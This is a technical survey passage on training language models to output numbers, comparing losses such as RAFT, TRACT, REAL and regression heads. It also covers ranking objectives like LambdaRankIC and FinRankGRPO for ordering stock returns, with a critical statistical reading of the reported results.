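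When there are few possible answers, a program can compute the model's probability for each one instead of sampling. This enumeration is exact for star ratings. For continuous values, the program has to choose a grid, and a coarse grid can miss the region where most of the probability lies. Lukasik and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all the probability is close to 0.7, but the grid contains only multiples of 0.5. The remaining probability is spread evenly across the grid, so enumeration returns 2.5. On sentence similarity, enumeration with an 11-point grid did slightly worse than sampling for all three sizes of FLAN-T5. For the largest, it also did worse than greedy decoding, with an RMSE of 0.741 against 0.713.

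Averaging samples is less reliable for returns than for ratings, because a return can be much further from the average. The asset in the earlier example, which loses 1% with probability 0.9 and gains 20% with probability 0.1, has a mean return of 1.1%. Sixteen samples contain no gain about 19% of the time, and their average is then −1%. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some limit. If the two answers start with different tokens, a limit of 0.9 would exclude the gain however many samples the user took.

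Song and Bahri warn that top-p and the similar top-k sampling can also select tokens that do not form a valid number. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that could not continue a valid number. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses constrained decoding to predict numerical properties of code, then takes the mean or median of the samples.

Even an exactly computed mean can be wrong if the model's distribution is wrong. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proves that on a scale from 0 to $N$, a model whose divergence from the truth is at most $\varepsilon$ can have a mean that is off by at least $\tfrac{N}{4}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. On a scale from 0 to 5 with a divergence of 0.01, the worst-case error is at least 0.125 points and, by Pinsker's inequality, at most about 0.35. Both bounds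 go to zero as the fit improves. The mode can be far from the true mean even when the model is perfect. If the truth is split almost evenly between 0 and $N$, the mode is about $N/2$ away.

### Adding distance to the token loss

Cross-entropy on tokens ignores numerical distance. If the correct answer is 1.0, "0.9" and "0.1" both start with the wrong digit, and the loss at that digit depends only on the probability the model assigned to "1".

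Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a term to cross-entropy that measures how far the predicted digit is from the correct one. They call it the Number Token Loss, and it comes in two versions. If $d^*$ is the correct digit and $p(d)$ the model's probability for digit $d$, the two terms are essentially

$$\Big(d^* - \sum_d p(d)\,d\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_d p(d)\,|d-d^*|$$

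The squared term compares the correct digit with the average predicted digit, so a model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 6 when the answer is 5 gets no penalty. The absolute term gives that model a penalty of 1, because it is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability would have to move to reach the correct digit.

The absolute term closes this loophole, but it makes the model's probabilities too concentrated. When the next digit is truly uncertain, the term's expected value is lowest if the model puts all its probability on the median digit, so adding the term to cross-entropy produces a loss that is no longer strictly proper. The squared term does not have this problem, because the true distribution already has the average that minimizes it.

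Zausinger and colleagues report consistent improvements on mathematical datasets and, on one regression task, the same accuracy as a model with a dedicated numerical output. They also saw improvements in models with up to 3 billion weights. *DEL* (2026) discusses a related loss, DIST², which compares the model's digit probabilities with a target distribution that accounts for distance.

Losses of this kind still treat each digit separately. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, point out that for a target of 100, the answers 101 and 200 each have one wrong token. Each wrong digit is off by one, so the distance between digits is the same for both answers.

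### Training the mean directly

Regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, is the method that Lukasik, Meng and colleagues propose. The program reads the model's probabilities for a few number tokens, computes their mean as RAIL would, and trains the model on the squared error of that mean:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k \mid x), \qquad \ell_{\text{RAFT}} = \left(y^* - \hat{y}(x)\right)^2$$

The calculation is differentiable, so training needs no sampling. The targets don't have to be whole numbers, because a model can predict 4.2 by putting a probability of 0.8 on "4" and 0.2 on "5".

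The table gives RMSE for the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma-2, an openly available Google model family. One training set contained 10,000 reviews of wireless products, and the other contained 4,887 sentence pairs. A regression head is an extra output layer that produces a number directly.

| Method | Reviews, 2B | Reviews, 9B | Similarity, 2B | Similarity, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
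| No fine-tuning, greedy | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| No fine-tuning, mean | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Cross-entropy, greedy | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Cross-entropy, mean | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Regression head | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| RAFT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On sentence similarity, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning of any kind, and RAFT was only slightly better than cross-entropy with the mean. On the reviews, RAFT nearly halved the error of cross-entropy for the larger model. This gap is surprisingly large, because with five possible ratings cross-entropy trains a five-way classifier, and 10,000 examples should be enough to bring the error of its mean prediction much closer to RAFT's. Some of the difference may come from how well each method happened to train.

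A smaller experiment in the same paper also suggests that the logarithm is not the culprit. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues rescaled the similarity scores to a value $t$ between 0 and 1 and trained PaLM-2 on the loss

$$-t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token "1". This is a cross-entropy, but its expected value is lowest when $p$ equals the mean of $t$. The RMSE was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger, against 0.63 and 0.54 with squared error. So a logarithmic loss can train a good mean, provided the numerical target enters the loss as a quantity and not as a label.

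RAFT changes what the token probabilities mean, because the tokens serve as adjustable outputs and the training loss constrains only their weighted sum. Using only the token "5" gave almost the same error as using all five digits, and so did assigning the values 1 to 5 to the letters "a" to "e". The trained model's mean is usable, but there is no reason to trust a median or the chance of a loss calculated from the same probabilities.

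### Scores that follow written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a number, but RAFT does not train that reasoning. Researchers have studied how to train it mainly in language models that grade other models' answers, usually on a scale of 1 to 5.

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combine cross-entropy on the reasoning with squared error on the score. For reasoning $s$ and a correct score $y^*$, the loss is

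$$\lambda\Big(\sum_k k\,p(k \mid x,s) - y^*\Big)^2 - \log p(s,y^* \mid x)$$

Training has two stages. The first trains the model on reasoning written by GPT-4. The resulting model then writes its own reasoning for every training example, and a program pairs that reasoning with the original correct score. The second stage starts again from the original model and trains it on these pairs.

The extra stage matters because the model must rely on its own reasoning in use. After the first stage, its RMSE on the training examples was 0.12 when given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when given its own. After the second stage, the model's RMSE was 0.45 both with the first-stage model's reasoning, on which it had trained, and with its own. The averages below are Pearson correlations with the reference scores on four test sets, for a model based on Mistral-7B.

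| Training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with reasoning, greedy score | 0.557 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy on the model's own reasoning, mean score | 0.617 |
| TRACT | 0.650 |

Adding reasoning helped less than changing the loss. RAFT without reasoning beat ordinary training with reasoning, and TRACT improved on RAFT by only 0.027. GPT-4 also produced the training scores, so the model partly learned to imitate GPT-4's grades.

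TRACT treats every piece of reasoning that the model wrote as a good example, including reasoning that leads to a poor score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to favour the reasoning that leads to better ones. For each training question the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning. For each piece $c$, a program computes the mean score $\hat{y}(x,c)$ from the digit probabilities and a reward of

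$$r = -\left(\hat{y}(x,c)-y^*\right)^2 + \lambda \log p(y^* \mid x,c)$$

The training program makes a piece of reasoning more likely if its reward is above the average of the other 15, and less likely if its reward is below that average. The reward also depends directly on the model's digit probabilities, so the program adjusts these by ordinary gradient descent and gives this adjustment a small weight.

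| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT loss with supplied reasoning | 55.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| TRACT | 63.2 | 63.1 | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 64.1 | 63.2 | not tested |
| REAL | 67.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |

These are again average Pearson correlations, multiplied by 100. REAL's gains came from the three test sets that differed most from the training data. On the fourth, which matches the training data, it did slightly worse than TRACT. For Mistral, RMSE also fell, from 1.103 to 0.968. (Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean is also the best prediction for Pearson correlation.)

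### Why an exact-match reward gets in the way

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues describe correlation collapsing during training with this reward. The final model was still slightly better than TRACT, so its main drawback was how little of REAL's improvement it achieved.

One reason is that an exact-match reward favours the mode. A second review might deserve four stars with probability 0.6 and five with probability 0.4. To be right as often as possible, the model should predict 5 for the keyboard review and 4 for the second review. This wrongly ranks the keyboard review higher, since its mean is 3.2 and the second review's is 4.4.

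The reward also stops providing information once the model is usually right. If all 16 pieces of reasoning lead to the correct answer of 5, they all earn the same reward, even if the model gives 5 a probability of 0.9 after some and 0.8 after others. REAL's reward can still distinguish them, because the means are 4.9 and 4.8 if the rest of the probability is on 4.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the negative squared error of the model's likeliest score. This reward takes distance into account, but it reached a correlation of only 63.4 on Mistral, no better than exact match. They conclude that REAL works because it combines a reward based on the whole distribution with direct adjustment of the digit probabilities. Their results suggest that the reward is the main reason, since the correlation was still 67.3 without the direct adjustment, compared with 67.9 for the full method.

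### Rewards for whole numbers

Chen, Tang and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to the digit-by-digit regression that Song and Bahri studied. They start with a model trained on cross-entropy and have it generate a complete number. The reward is the negative squared error of that number, so if the target is 100, an answer of 101 gets a much higher reward than an answer of 200. They report that this method beat regression heads and the token-level distance losses on a benchmark of about 100 tabular regression tasks and on predicting code metrics.

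This seems to conflict with REAL's experiment, where a similar reward hardly helped. A likely explanation is that the graders chose from only a few scores and already gave the right one in many cases, so the rewards were often identical, whereas numbers with many digits vary more from sample to sample.

This kind of reward differs from RAFT in an important way. For a sampled answer $\hat{y}$ and a known outcome $y$,

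$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}-y)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-y\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})$$

RAFT minimises only the squared error of the model's predicted mean. A reward on sampled numbers also penalises their variance, so the best strategy is to give the same answer every time, as close as possible to the mean outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may sharpen the distribution, and they see needing fewer samples as a practical benefit. However, the spread of the answers then no longer indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

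Lukasik, Meng and colleagues compared the two losses on sentence similarity, using a fixed set of digits instead of random samples. The RMSE was 0.40 for RAFT and 0.98 for the loss that includes the variance. They argue that the second loss pushes the model towards a single whole number, which loses precision. But rounding alone would raise an RMSE of 0.40 to only about 0.5, so the second loss was probably also harder to train with.

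### Regression heads

A regression head avoids printing numbers altogether. When the model reads a text, it produces a list of internal values $h(x)$, and the head converts them into a prediction:

$$\hat{y}(x) = b + w^{\top}h(x)$$

A model trained on squared error predicts approximately the mean of the target distribution, and one trained on absolute error predicts approximately the median. A histogram head represents the whole distribution by outputting a probability for each of many bins.

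RAFT's advantage over a head was small in most tests. On the wireless reviews, a head that used one token's score had an RMSE of 0.51 with the smaller Gemma model, against 0.47 for RAFT, and 0.46 with the larger model, against 0.45. A head that averaged the model's internal values over the whole text did about as well, but heads that took the minimum or maximum of those values had errors above 1.1. On music reviews, the head did slightly better than RAFT with the 27-billion-weight Gemma model.

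RAFT probably benefits from its starting point. Before any training, its prediction is the same as RAIL's, whereas a new head starts with arbitrary weights. When Lukasik, Meng and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with random weights, the head had an RMSE of 0.94, against 1.85 for RAFT.

Older and smaller models can also be competitive. Training all 356 million weights of RoBERTa Large together with a head gave an RMSE of 0.59 on sentence similarity, the same as the 2-billion-weight Gemma model trained with cross-entropy and greedy decoding. Training only the head, with RoBERTa frozen, gave an RMSE above 1.

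### When correlation improves but error gets worse

Papers on grading often report correlation, but a higher correlation does not guarantee more accurate numbers. If predictions have mean $\mu_{\hat y}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\hat y}$, outcomes have $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$, and $r$ is their Pearson correlation, then

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_{\hat y}-\mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_{\hat y}-\sigma_y)^2 + 2\sigma_{\hat y}\sigma_y(1-r)$$

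Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, the right average and a standard deviation of 0.6 have an RMSE of 0.80. If the correlation and the predictions' standard deviation both rise to 0.7 but their average is 0.5 too high, the RMSE is 0.87.

Greedy decoding gives many items the same whole-number score. Taking the mean, as RAIL does, can separate them, which tends to improve the ordering. But the mean also includes any probability that the model wrongly assigns to distant values. If the model gives a five-star review a 0.8 probability of being 5 and a 0.2 probability of being 1, the mean is 4.2, whereas greedy decoding correctly predicts 5. If every prediction is too low by a similar amount, the correlation hardly changes but the error rises.

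Enumeration can give the wrong mean if the program does not rescale the probabilities of the numbers to add up to one. For example, if a tenth of the model's probability goes to text that is not a number, every mean comes out about 10% too low.

In one case in the RAFT experiments, replacing greedy decoding with the mean raised the RMSE from 0.78 to 0.86, for the larger Gemma model trained with cross-entropy on wireless reviews. In the REAL experiments, giving the direct adjustment of the digit probabilities full weight instead of the small default weight lowered the RMSE from 0.968 to 0.935, but it also lowered the correlation from 67.9 to 66.7. The choice between those two settings depends on whether the order of the predictions or the size of their errors matters more.

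### Choosing a method

The options depend mostly on what the user can access and how many labelled examples they have.

| Access | No labels | Hundreds of labels | Thousands of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Mean or median of 8 to 16 answers | The same, with a slope and intercept fitted to the labels | Fine-tune a small open model instead |
| Token probabilities | Mean or median over all possible answers, or over samples | The same, with the temperature chosen on the labels | Fine-tune a small open model instead |
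| Model weights | As for token probabilities | As for token probabilities | RAFT or a regression head |

For the middle column, Lukasik and colleagues chose a temperature using 500 labelled examples, and the improvement persisted on the remaining 1,000. A slope and intercept can correct predictions that are uniformly too high, too low or too spread out, and the order of the predictions stays the same if the slope is positive.

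Fine-tuning is worth trying once there are about a thousand labels, and the choice of loss may matter less than having the labels. Fine-tuning on 1,000 sentence-similarity examples reduced the larger Gemma model's RMSE from 1.31 to 0.57 with cross-entropy and to 0.56 with RAFT. TRACT and REAL suit tasks where the model has to reason before it answers, but both papers used about 100,000 training examples, so it's unclear how well the methods work with far fewer.

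None of these experiments involved stock returns. In the sentence-similarity data, the text largely determines the score, and RAFT's predictions had a correlation of about 0.94 with people's judgements. Return forecasts have a correlation closer to 0.02 with actual returns, so a model would learn almost nothing about returns from a thousand labels, though that many is plenty for grading sentence similarity. A large model could easily fit the noise in the return labels, whichever loss it was trained with.

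RAFT and an ordinary regression head are good choices if the user needs only the mean. A trader who also needs the chance of losing a lot of money would do better to keep a training method that fits the whole distribution, such as cross-entropy on the digits or a histogram head, and calculate the mean from that distribution.

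## Predicting an order: rank correlation as a training target

A trader choosing stocks to buy may not care what number a model gives each one, as long as better stocks get higher numbers. Training the model directly on rank IC would then make sense, but this is difficult.

Unlike squared error, which can be computed for each forecast separately, rank correlation needs a list of forecasts, because a single forecast has no rank. Zhang and colleagues point out that rank correlation therefore can't serve as the reward for an individual prediction.

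Rank correlation also has no useful gradient. Suppose a model scores three stocks 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Raising the last score to 0.15 leaves the order, and so the correlation, unchanged. Raising it to 0.21 moves the stock up a place, and the correlation jumps. The gradient measures how the correlation responds to a tiny change in the scores, so it is zero everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined. Ordinary training uses the gradient to update the model, so a zero gradient would leave the model unchanged.

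### When the mean gives the best order

REAL avoids both problems by training on squared error. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a lemma about Pearson correlation, which is calculated from values instead of ranks. The model reads an input $x$ and writes reasoning $c$, and the true score is $y^*$. The lemma assumes that $c$ contains no information about $y^*$ beyond what is in $x$, and that both $y^*$ and its conditional mean $\mu = \mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x, c]$ vary from case to case.

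Any prediction $\hat y$ computed from $x$ and $c$ has the same covariance with $y^*$ as with $\mu$, because the remainder $y^* - \mu$ averages zero whatever $x$ and $c$ are. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(\hat y, y^*) = \operatorname{corr}(\hat y, \mu)\cdot\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_{y^*}}$$

The ratio on the right does not depend on the prediction. The other factor is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when $\hat y = a\mu + b$ with $a > 0$. The conditional mean has this form and minimises squared error, so the optimum of squared-error training also has the highest possible correlation. The proof holds even if the reasoning carries extra information.

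The lemma does not extend to Spearman correlation. In the earlier two-asset example, a rare 20% gain gives asset A the higher mean return, although asset B usually does better. If we pool many dates into one list and always give A the higher score because its mean is higher, the Pearson correlation between scores and returns is about +0.07, but the Spearman correlation is about −0.78. Converting returns to ranks reduces A's rare gain to a small step above B's 0.5%, so it no longer makes up for the frequent losses.

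Rank IC is also an average over dates, unlike the lemma's correlation. With two assets, Pearson and Spearman correlation are the same within a date, so ranking A first gives an average of −0.8 on both. A model trained on the average within-date Pearson correlation is therefore not guaranteed to learn the mean either.

Sorting by the mean maximises expected rank IC if the stocks' returns are independent and their distributions differ only in their averages. When the distributions differ in shape, the user can instead replace each return with its rank on that date and train on squared error as before. The lemma then applies to the ranks, so the best prediction is the expected rank. This is 1.1 for B and 1.9 for A, which correctly puts B first.

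### Pairs, the top of the list and the whole list

Search engines have to order results, and researchers in that field developed surrogates, meaning smooth losses that stand in for a measure of order. RankNet compares two items at a time. It converts the difference between their scores into a probability that item $i$ belongs above item $j$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the probability changes with the scores. If $i$ finished above $j$, the loss is $-\log P_{ij}$. This is cross-entropy again, applied to the winner of a comparison instead of the next token, and it changes smoothly with the scores. Lin and colleagues note that this loss corresponds closely to Kendall's tau, which counts every misordered pair equally.

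The first few results matter most in search, and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives them the most weight. Each item contributes a gain that depends on its true relevance, divided by $\log_2(1+r)$, where $r$ is its position in the predicted list. An item's gain therefore counts in full in first place, at 63% in second and at 29% in tenth. NDCG is the sum of these discounted gains divided by the sum for a perfectly ordered list.

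The table shows how much each measure falls when two stocks swap places in a perfectly ranked list of five. The NDCG values use relevance grades from 4 down to 0 and the usual gain of $2^y - 1$ for grade $y$.

| Pair swapped | Kendall's tau | NDCG | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.1 |
| Bottom two | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| First and last | 1.4 | 0.431 | 1.6 |

NDCG gives little weight to mistakes at the bottom of the list, which suits a search engine but not a fund that sells the worst stocks short. Kendall's tau weights both ends equally, but it penalises small displacements more and large ones less than Spearman correlation does.

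LambdaRank, a later method, adapts RankNet to a chosen measure. It multiplies the gradient for each pair by the amount the measure would change if the two items swapped places. Lin and colleagues worked out this amount for rank IC and call the result LambdaRankIC. Let $\hat r_i$ be the predicted rank of stock $i$ and $\tilde y_i$ its actual rank. Without ties, both sets of ranks are the numbers 1 to $n$, with mean $(n+1)/2$ and variance $(n^2-1)/12$, so the correlation is

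$$\rho = \frac{12\left(\sum_i \hat r_i \tilde y_i - n\left(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\right)^2\right)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Only the sum of products depends on the predicted order. Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes two of its terms, from $\hat r_i\tilde y_i + \hat r_j\tilde y_j$ to $\hat r_j\tilde y_i + \hat r_i\tilde y_j$. The difference is $(\hat r_j-\hat r_i)(\tilde y_i-\tilde y_j)$, and therefore

$$|\Delta\rho| = \frac{12\,|\hat r_i-\hat r_j|\,|\tilde y_i-\tilde y_j|}{n(n^2-1)}$$

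For five stocks, the denominator is 120. Swapping neighbours in a perfect list lowers the rank correlation by 12 × 1 × 1 / 120 = 0.1, and swapping first with last lowers it by 12 × 4 × 4 / 120 = 1.6, as in the table. With 500 stocks, even swapping first with last lowers it by only about 0.024.

Lin and colleagues prove that their loss is an upper bound on $1-\rho$, so a low enough loss would guarantee a high correlation. But the bound is very loose. For 500 stocks in random order with almost equal scores, it averages about 334, although $1-\rho$ can never exceed 2. The pair weights also make the training signal a pseudo-gradient, which isn't guaranteed to lead to the best order. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

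### LambdaRankIC on simulated and real stocks

Lin and colleagues trained XGBoost, which, like CatBoost, combines many decision trees. They did not train a language model, although they say the objective could also be used with neural networks.

Their first simulation had 500 stocks over 120 months, and ten features determined the returns exactly. Rank IC on the test months rose from 0.772 after one tree to 0.949 after 1,000, so the method can learn an order when there is no noise.

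Lin and colleagues then used 100 features, added fat-tailed noise and compared LambdaRankIC with squared error and NDCG. With the most noise, LambdaRankIC reached a rank IC of 0.280, against 0.248 for squared error. With less noise it did worse than the better of the two alternatives, scoring 0.821 against 0.867 in the easiest setting and 0.634 against 0.647 in the middle one, so their conclusion that it was consistently better across all the simulations is wrong. They suggest that it needed more than 1,000 trees. This may be true of the easiest setting, where it was still improving at the end, but in the middle setting it had peaked after 665 trees.

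The noisy setting is the most relevant to investors, but its signal still accounts for 9% of the variance, far more than in real monthly returns. It makes sense that ranks help most when the noise is large, since they limit the influence of extreme returns.

The real data covered 21,396 US securities from 1964 to 2024, with 94 characteristics for each company. The models trained on ten years of data, used the next five to choose settings, and forecast the following year. The portfolios held long positions in the top tenth of stocks and short positions in the bottom tenth, weighted by company size.

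| Model and objective | Rank IC | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.047 | 0.74 |
| Neural network, squared error | 0.043 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, squared error | 0.042 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost, pairs (RankNet) | 0.083 | 0.57 |
| XGBoost, NDCG | 0.086 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost, LambdaRankIC | 0.115 | 0.92 |

All three ranking objectives achieved at least roughly double the rank IC of XGBoost trained with squared error. These differences are too large to be sampling noise. LambdaRankIC's monthly rank IC had a standard deviation of 0.111, which over about 550 test months gives a standard error near 0.005.

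The loss may not explain all of the improvement. The regression models learned from raw returns, which include market-wide rises and falls that don't affect the order, while the ranking models compared stocks only within the same month. A regression on each month's ranks would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the labels, but the comparison didn't include one. It would also be much simpler to implement than LambdaRankIC.

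Models that ranked stocks better did not always produce better portfolios. The pairwise and NDCG models had about twice the rank IC of the regressions but lower Sharpe ratios. Rank IC counts every stock equally, whereas these portfolios depend mostly on large companies at the two ends of the ranking. Training on a measure also did not always give the best score on that measure. On NDCG for the top 100 stocks, the model trained on NDCG scored 0.531 and LambdaRankIC scored 0.542.

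### Rewarding a language model for its ranking

A language model can write out a whole ranking as one answer, which can then be scored by its rank correlation with the actual order. Reinforcement learning can use this correlation as a reward because it needs only a score for each sampled answer, not a gradient through the ranks. *FinRankGRPO* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

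Each week the model received the date and a summary of financial headlines, and had to rank 15 exchange-traded funds by their expected return over the next week. Three of the funds track large, medium and small US companies, ten track sectors such as energy and real estate, and the other two track gold and commodities. The model was trained on data from 2010 to 2019 and tested on 314 weeks from 2020 to 2025.

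The model first learned to imitate rankings and reasoning written by three commercial models, with Deng and colleagues keeping whichever answer turned out most accurate each time. Reinforcement learning followed. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and the training program compared their rewards with each other, as in REAL. An invalid list earned −1. For a valid list with Spearman correlation $\rho$, the reward was

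$$R = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-\rho}} & \text{if } \rho > 0\\[2mm] \rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0\end{cases}$$

An exact-match reward does not work for this task. Fifteen funds can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, and in the training run that Deng and colleagues examined, no sampled answer matched the true order. The model had nothing to learn from because every answer received a reward of zero and none scored above average. With the Spearman-based reward, about 99.5% of answers received a nonzero reward.

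However, this reward differs from Spearman correlation because it jumps from 0 to 0.5 when $\rho$ becomes positive, then rises only to 0.73 for a perfect order. Suppose one ranking has a correlation of 0.1 with probability 0.8 and −0.6 otherwise, while another has 0.6 with probability 0.4 and −0.2 otherwise. The second has the higher average correlation (0.12 against −0.04), but the first has the higher expected reward (0.30 against 0.14). Training on this reward therefore favours rankings that are slightly right most of the time, even if their average correlation is lower.

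The table gives the average weekly rank correlation in the test. Deng and colleagues started each reward variant from the same model, which had finished the imitation stage.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Momentum (return over the previous two weeks) | −0.027 |
| Random order | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 0.009 |
| Kendall's tau reward | 0.012 |
| Exact-match reward | 0.013 |
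| After imitation only | 0.014 |
| Reward from NDCG of the top three | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, prompted | 0.015 |
| LambdaMART (LambdaRank with trees) | 0.015 |
| Spearman-based reward | 0.018 |

### A gain smaller than the noise

Changing the reward from exact match to Spearman raised rank correlation from 0.013 to 0.018. To see how much this means, consider a forecaster with no skill. The Spearman correlation of a random order of $n$ items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.267 for 15 funds. Averaged over 314 independent weeks, the standard error is

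$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{314}} \approx 0.015$$

The best result is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors above zero. The gain from changing the reward is a third of a standard error, and no larger than the 0.005 that a random order scored. When two models are tested in the same weeks, some of the same random variation affects both scores, so the difference between them is more precise than either score. But the gain would still reach two standard errors only if the models' weekly results had a correlation of about 0.99.

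The true standard error is probably larger than 0.015. Deng and colleagues report weekly correlations for the model ranging from −0.807 to 0.864. For random orders, a correlation beyond ±0.8 should occur less than once in a thousand weeks. The funds tend to move in groups, so a ranking that places technology above utilities can be almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

Deng and colleagues report a much narrower 95% interval, from 0.0151 to 0.0213. They calculated it from the variation among five runs of the method, all tested on the same weeks, so it describes how much the result would change if they repeated the runs, not how much it would change in another six years of markets. An interval based on the variation among weeks would extend from about −0.01 to 0.05. Even across runs, the improvement over exact match was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.13).

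Momentum's correlation of −0.027 is further from zero than that of any trained model. Reversing a ranking reverses the sign of its correlation, so buying the funds that had recently done worst would have scored 0.027. That rule is chosen with hindsight, but its score shows how easily a simple rule can match these results by chance.

Other tests in the paper add little support for the method. When Deng and colleagues applied it to 24 individual stocks, the trained model's Kendall's tau was −0.012. They also prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 in two ways. Tau was 0.013 when they asked for each fund's return and sorted the numbers, and 0.006 when they asked directly for a ranking and gave one worked example. This goes against the paper's premise that language models rank better than they predict numbers, although the difference is again within the noise.

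Look-ahead contamination is another concern because Qwen3-4B came out in April 2025, so its pretraining text may describe most of the test period, and the prompt included the date. Deng and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on June to December 2025. The trained model scored 0.047, compared with 0.011 before training. With only about 30 weeks of data, the standard error is about 0.05, so this test can't distinguish skill from luck.

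*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) adds that a rank IC of zero is not always the right benchmark. On its intraday data, a random walk inflated the within-day rank IC of a forecast that predicted mean reversion. The paper recommends checking rank measures against a null distribution with randomised signs.

Noise also limits how much the model can learn from the Spearman-based reward. Nearly every answer gets some reward, but a week's correlation varies by about 0.27 by chance, more than ten times the skill the model might acquire. The training windows overlap and cover only about 520 separate weeks. Reinforcement learning used the half of the windows on which the commercial models' best rankings had done worst, so the training data probably included too many weeks in which the obvious reading of the news was wrong.

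### Flat forecasts and per-series losses

Models of numerical series also struggle to order stocks. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks. The forecasts were almost flat and ordered the stocks poorly. The problem largely disappeared when they used the same method to forecast trading volume for the same stocks.

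One of the two causes they identify for flat forecasts is that returns are hard to predict, so the best forecasts vary much less than the returns, as the earlier arithmetic for a correlation of 0.02 showed. This kind of flatness is correct, and making the forecasts larger would not improve their order.

The other cause is that the training loss scores each series separately. Suppose one stock returns 1% and another 2%. Forecasts of 2% and 3% rank them correctly, while forecasts of 2% and 1% reverse the order. Both pairs have the same squared error because every forecast is off by one percentage point. An error shared by all stocks leaves their order unchanged, but a per-series loss penalizes it as much as errors of the same size that change the order.

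Wan and colleagues checked the training objectives of 18 time-series models, including Chronos and TimesFM, which Rahimikia and colleagues tested on daily returns. The objectives included squared error, quantile losses, likelihood and cross-entropy, and none scored a whole cross-section together.

This second cause matters only because real models fall short of the optimum. A model that learned every stock's exact conditional mean would gain from training on the stocks together only where mean and expected rank differ, as in the two-asset example. But returns are so noisy that no model gets close to the exact means, and a loss that compares stocks can direct the model's limited accuracy towards getting the order right.

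### Combining value and rank

The Pearson correlation between scores and returns on a given date changes smoothly with the scores, so a model can train on it directly as long as each batch contains all the stocks for that date. Wan and colleagues found that training this way improved the ranking but produced forecasts with more than 20 times the spread of the actual returns. Such a loss doesn't control the size of the forecasts, because multiplying them all by 20 leaves the correlation unchanged.

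Calibrank adds squared error to the correlation term, with a weight that balances the two. It nearly tripled the cross-sectional correlation and kept the forecasts' spread close to that of the returns. The correlation improved for all twelve types of model tested.

But a spread close to that of the returns is far too large to minimize squared error. If the correlation is 0.05 and the forecasts vary as much as the returns, the mean squared error is 1.9 times the variance of returns. Forecasting the average return for every stock would reduce it to 1.0 times the variance. Calibrank's forecasts are on a sensible scale for display, but anyone who needs expected returns would still have to shrink them.

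In *RankGLU*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller improvement from a similar change. They added a correlation term to the loss of a model for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and standardised the model's scores within each date. The average within-date Pearson correlation across five training runs rose from 0.0654 to 0.0697. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the original model's runs (0.0052), and the experiment did not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the standardisation.

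Zhou, Ma and Costa Sperb (2026), in *LENS*, combine squared error with RankNet:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RankNet}}$$

The weight $\phi$ sets how much order matters. The RankNet term skips pairs of stocks whose returns were nearly equal, since their order is mostly noise. The language model o3-mini supplies a map of relationships between companies, such as supplier and customer, but the trained predictor is a graph network that combines this map with prices and news.

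One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank of the day's best stock, which is 1 if the model always puts that stock first and ½ if it always puts it second. On 450 stocks from the S&P 500, LENS scored 0.037. Asking o3-mini to predict the returns directly scored 0.023, and random guessing would score about 0.015. The best competing model scored 0.0365, so LENS was barely ahead on this measure, although its portfolios earned more. Zhou and colleagues' controlled comparisons tested the relationship map and how the network uses it, so they don't show how much the mixed loss contributed.

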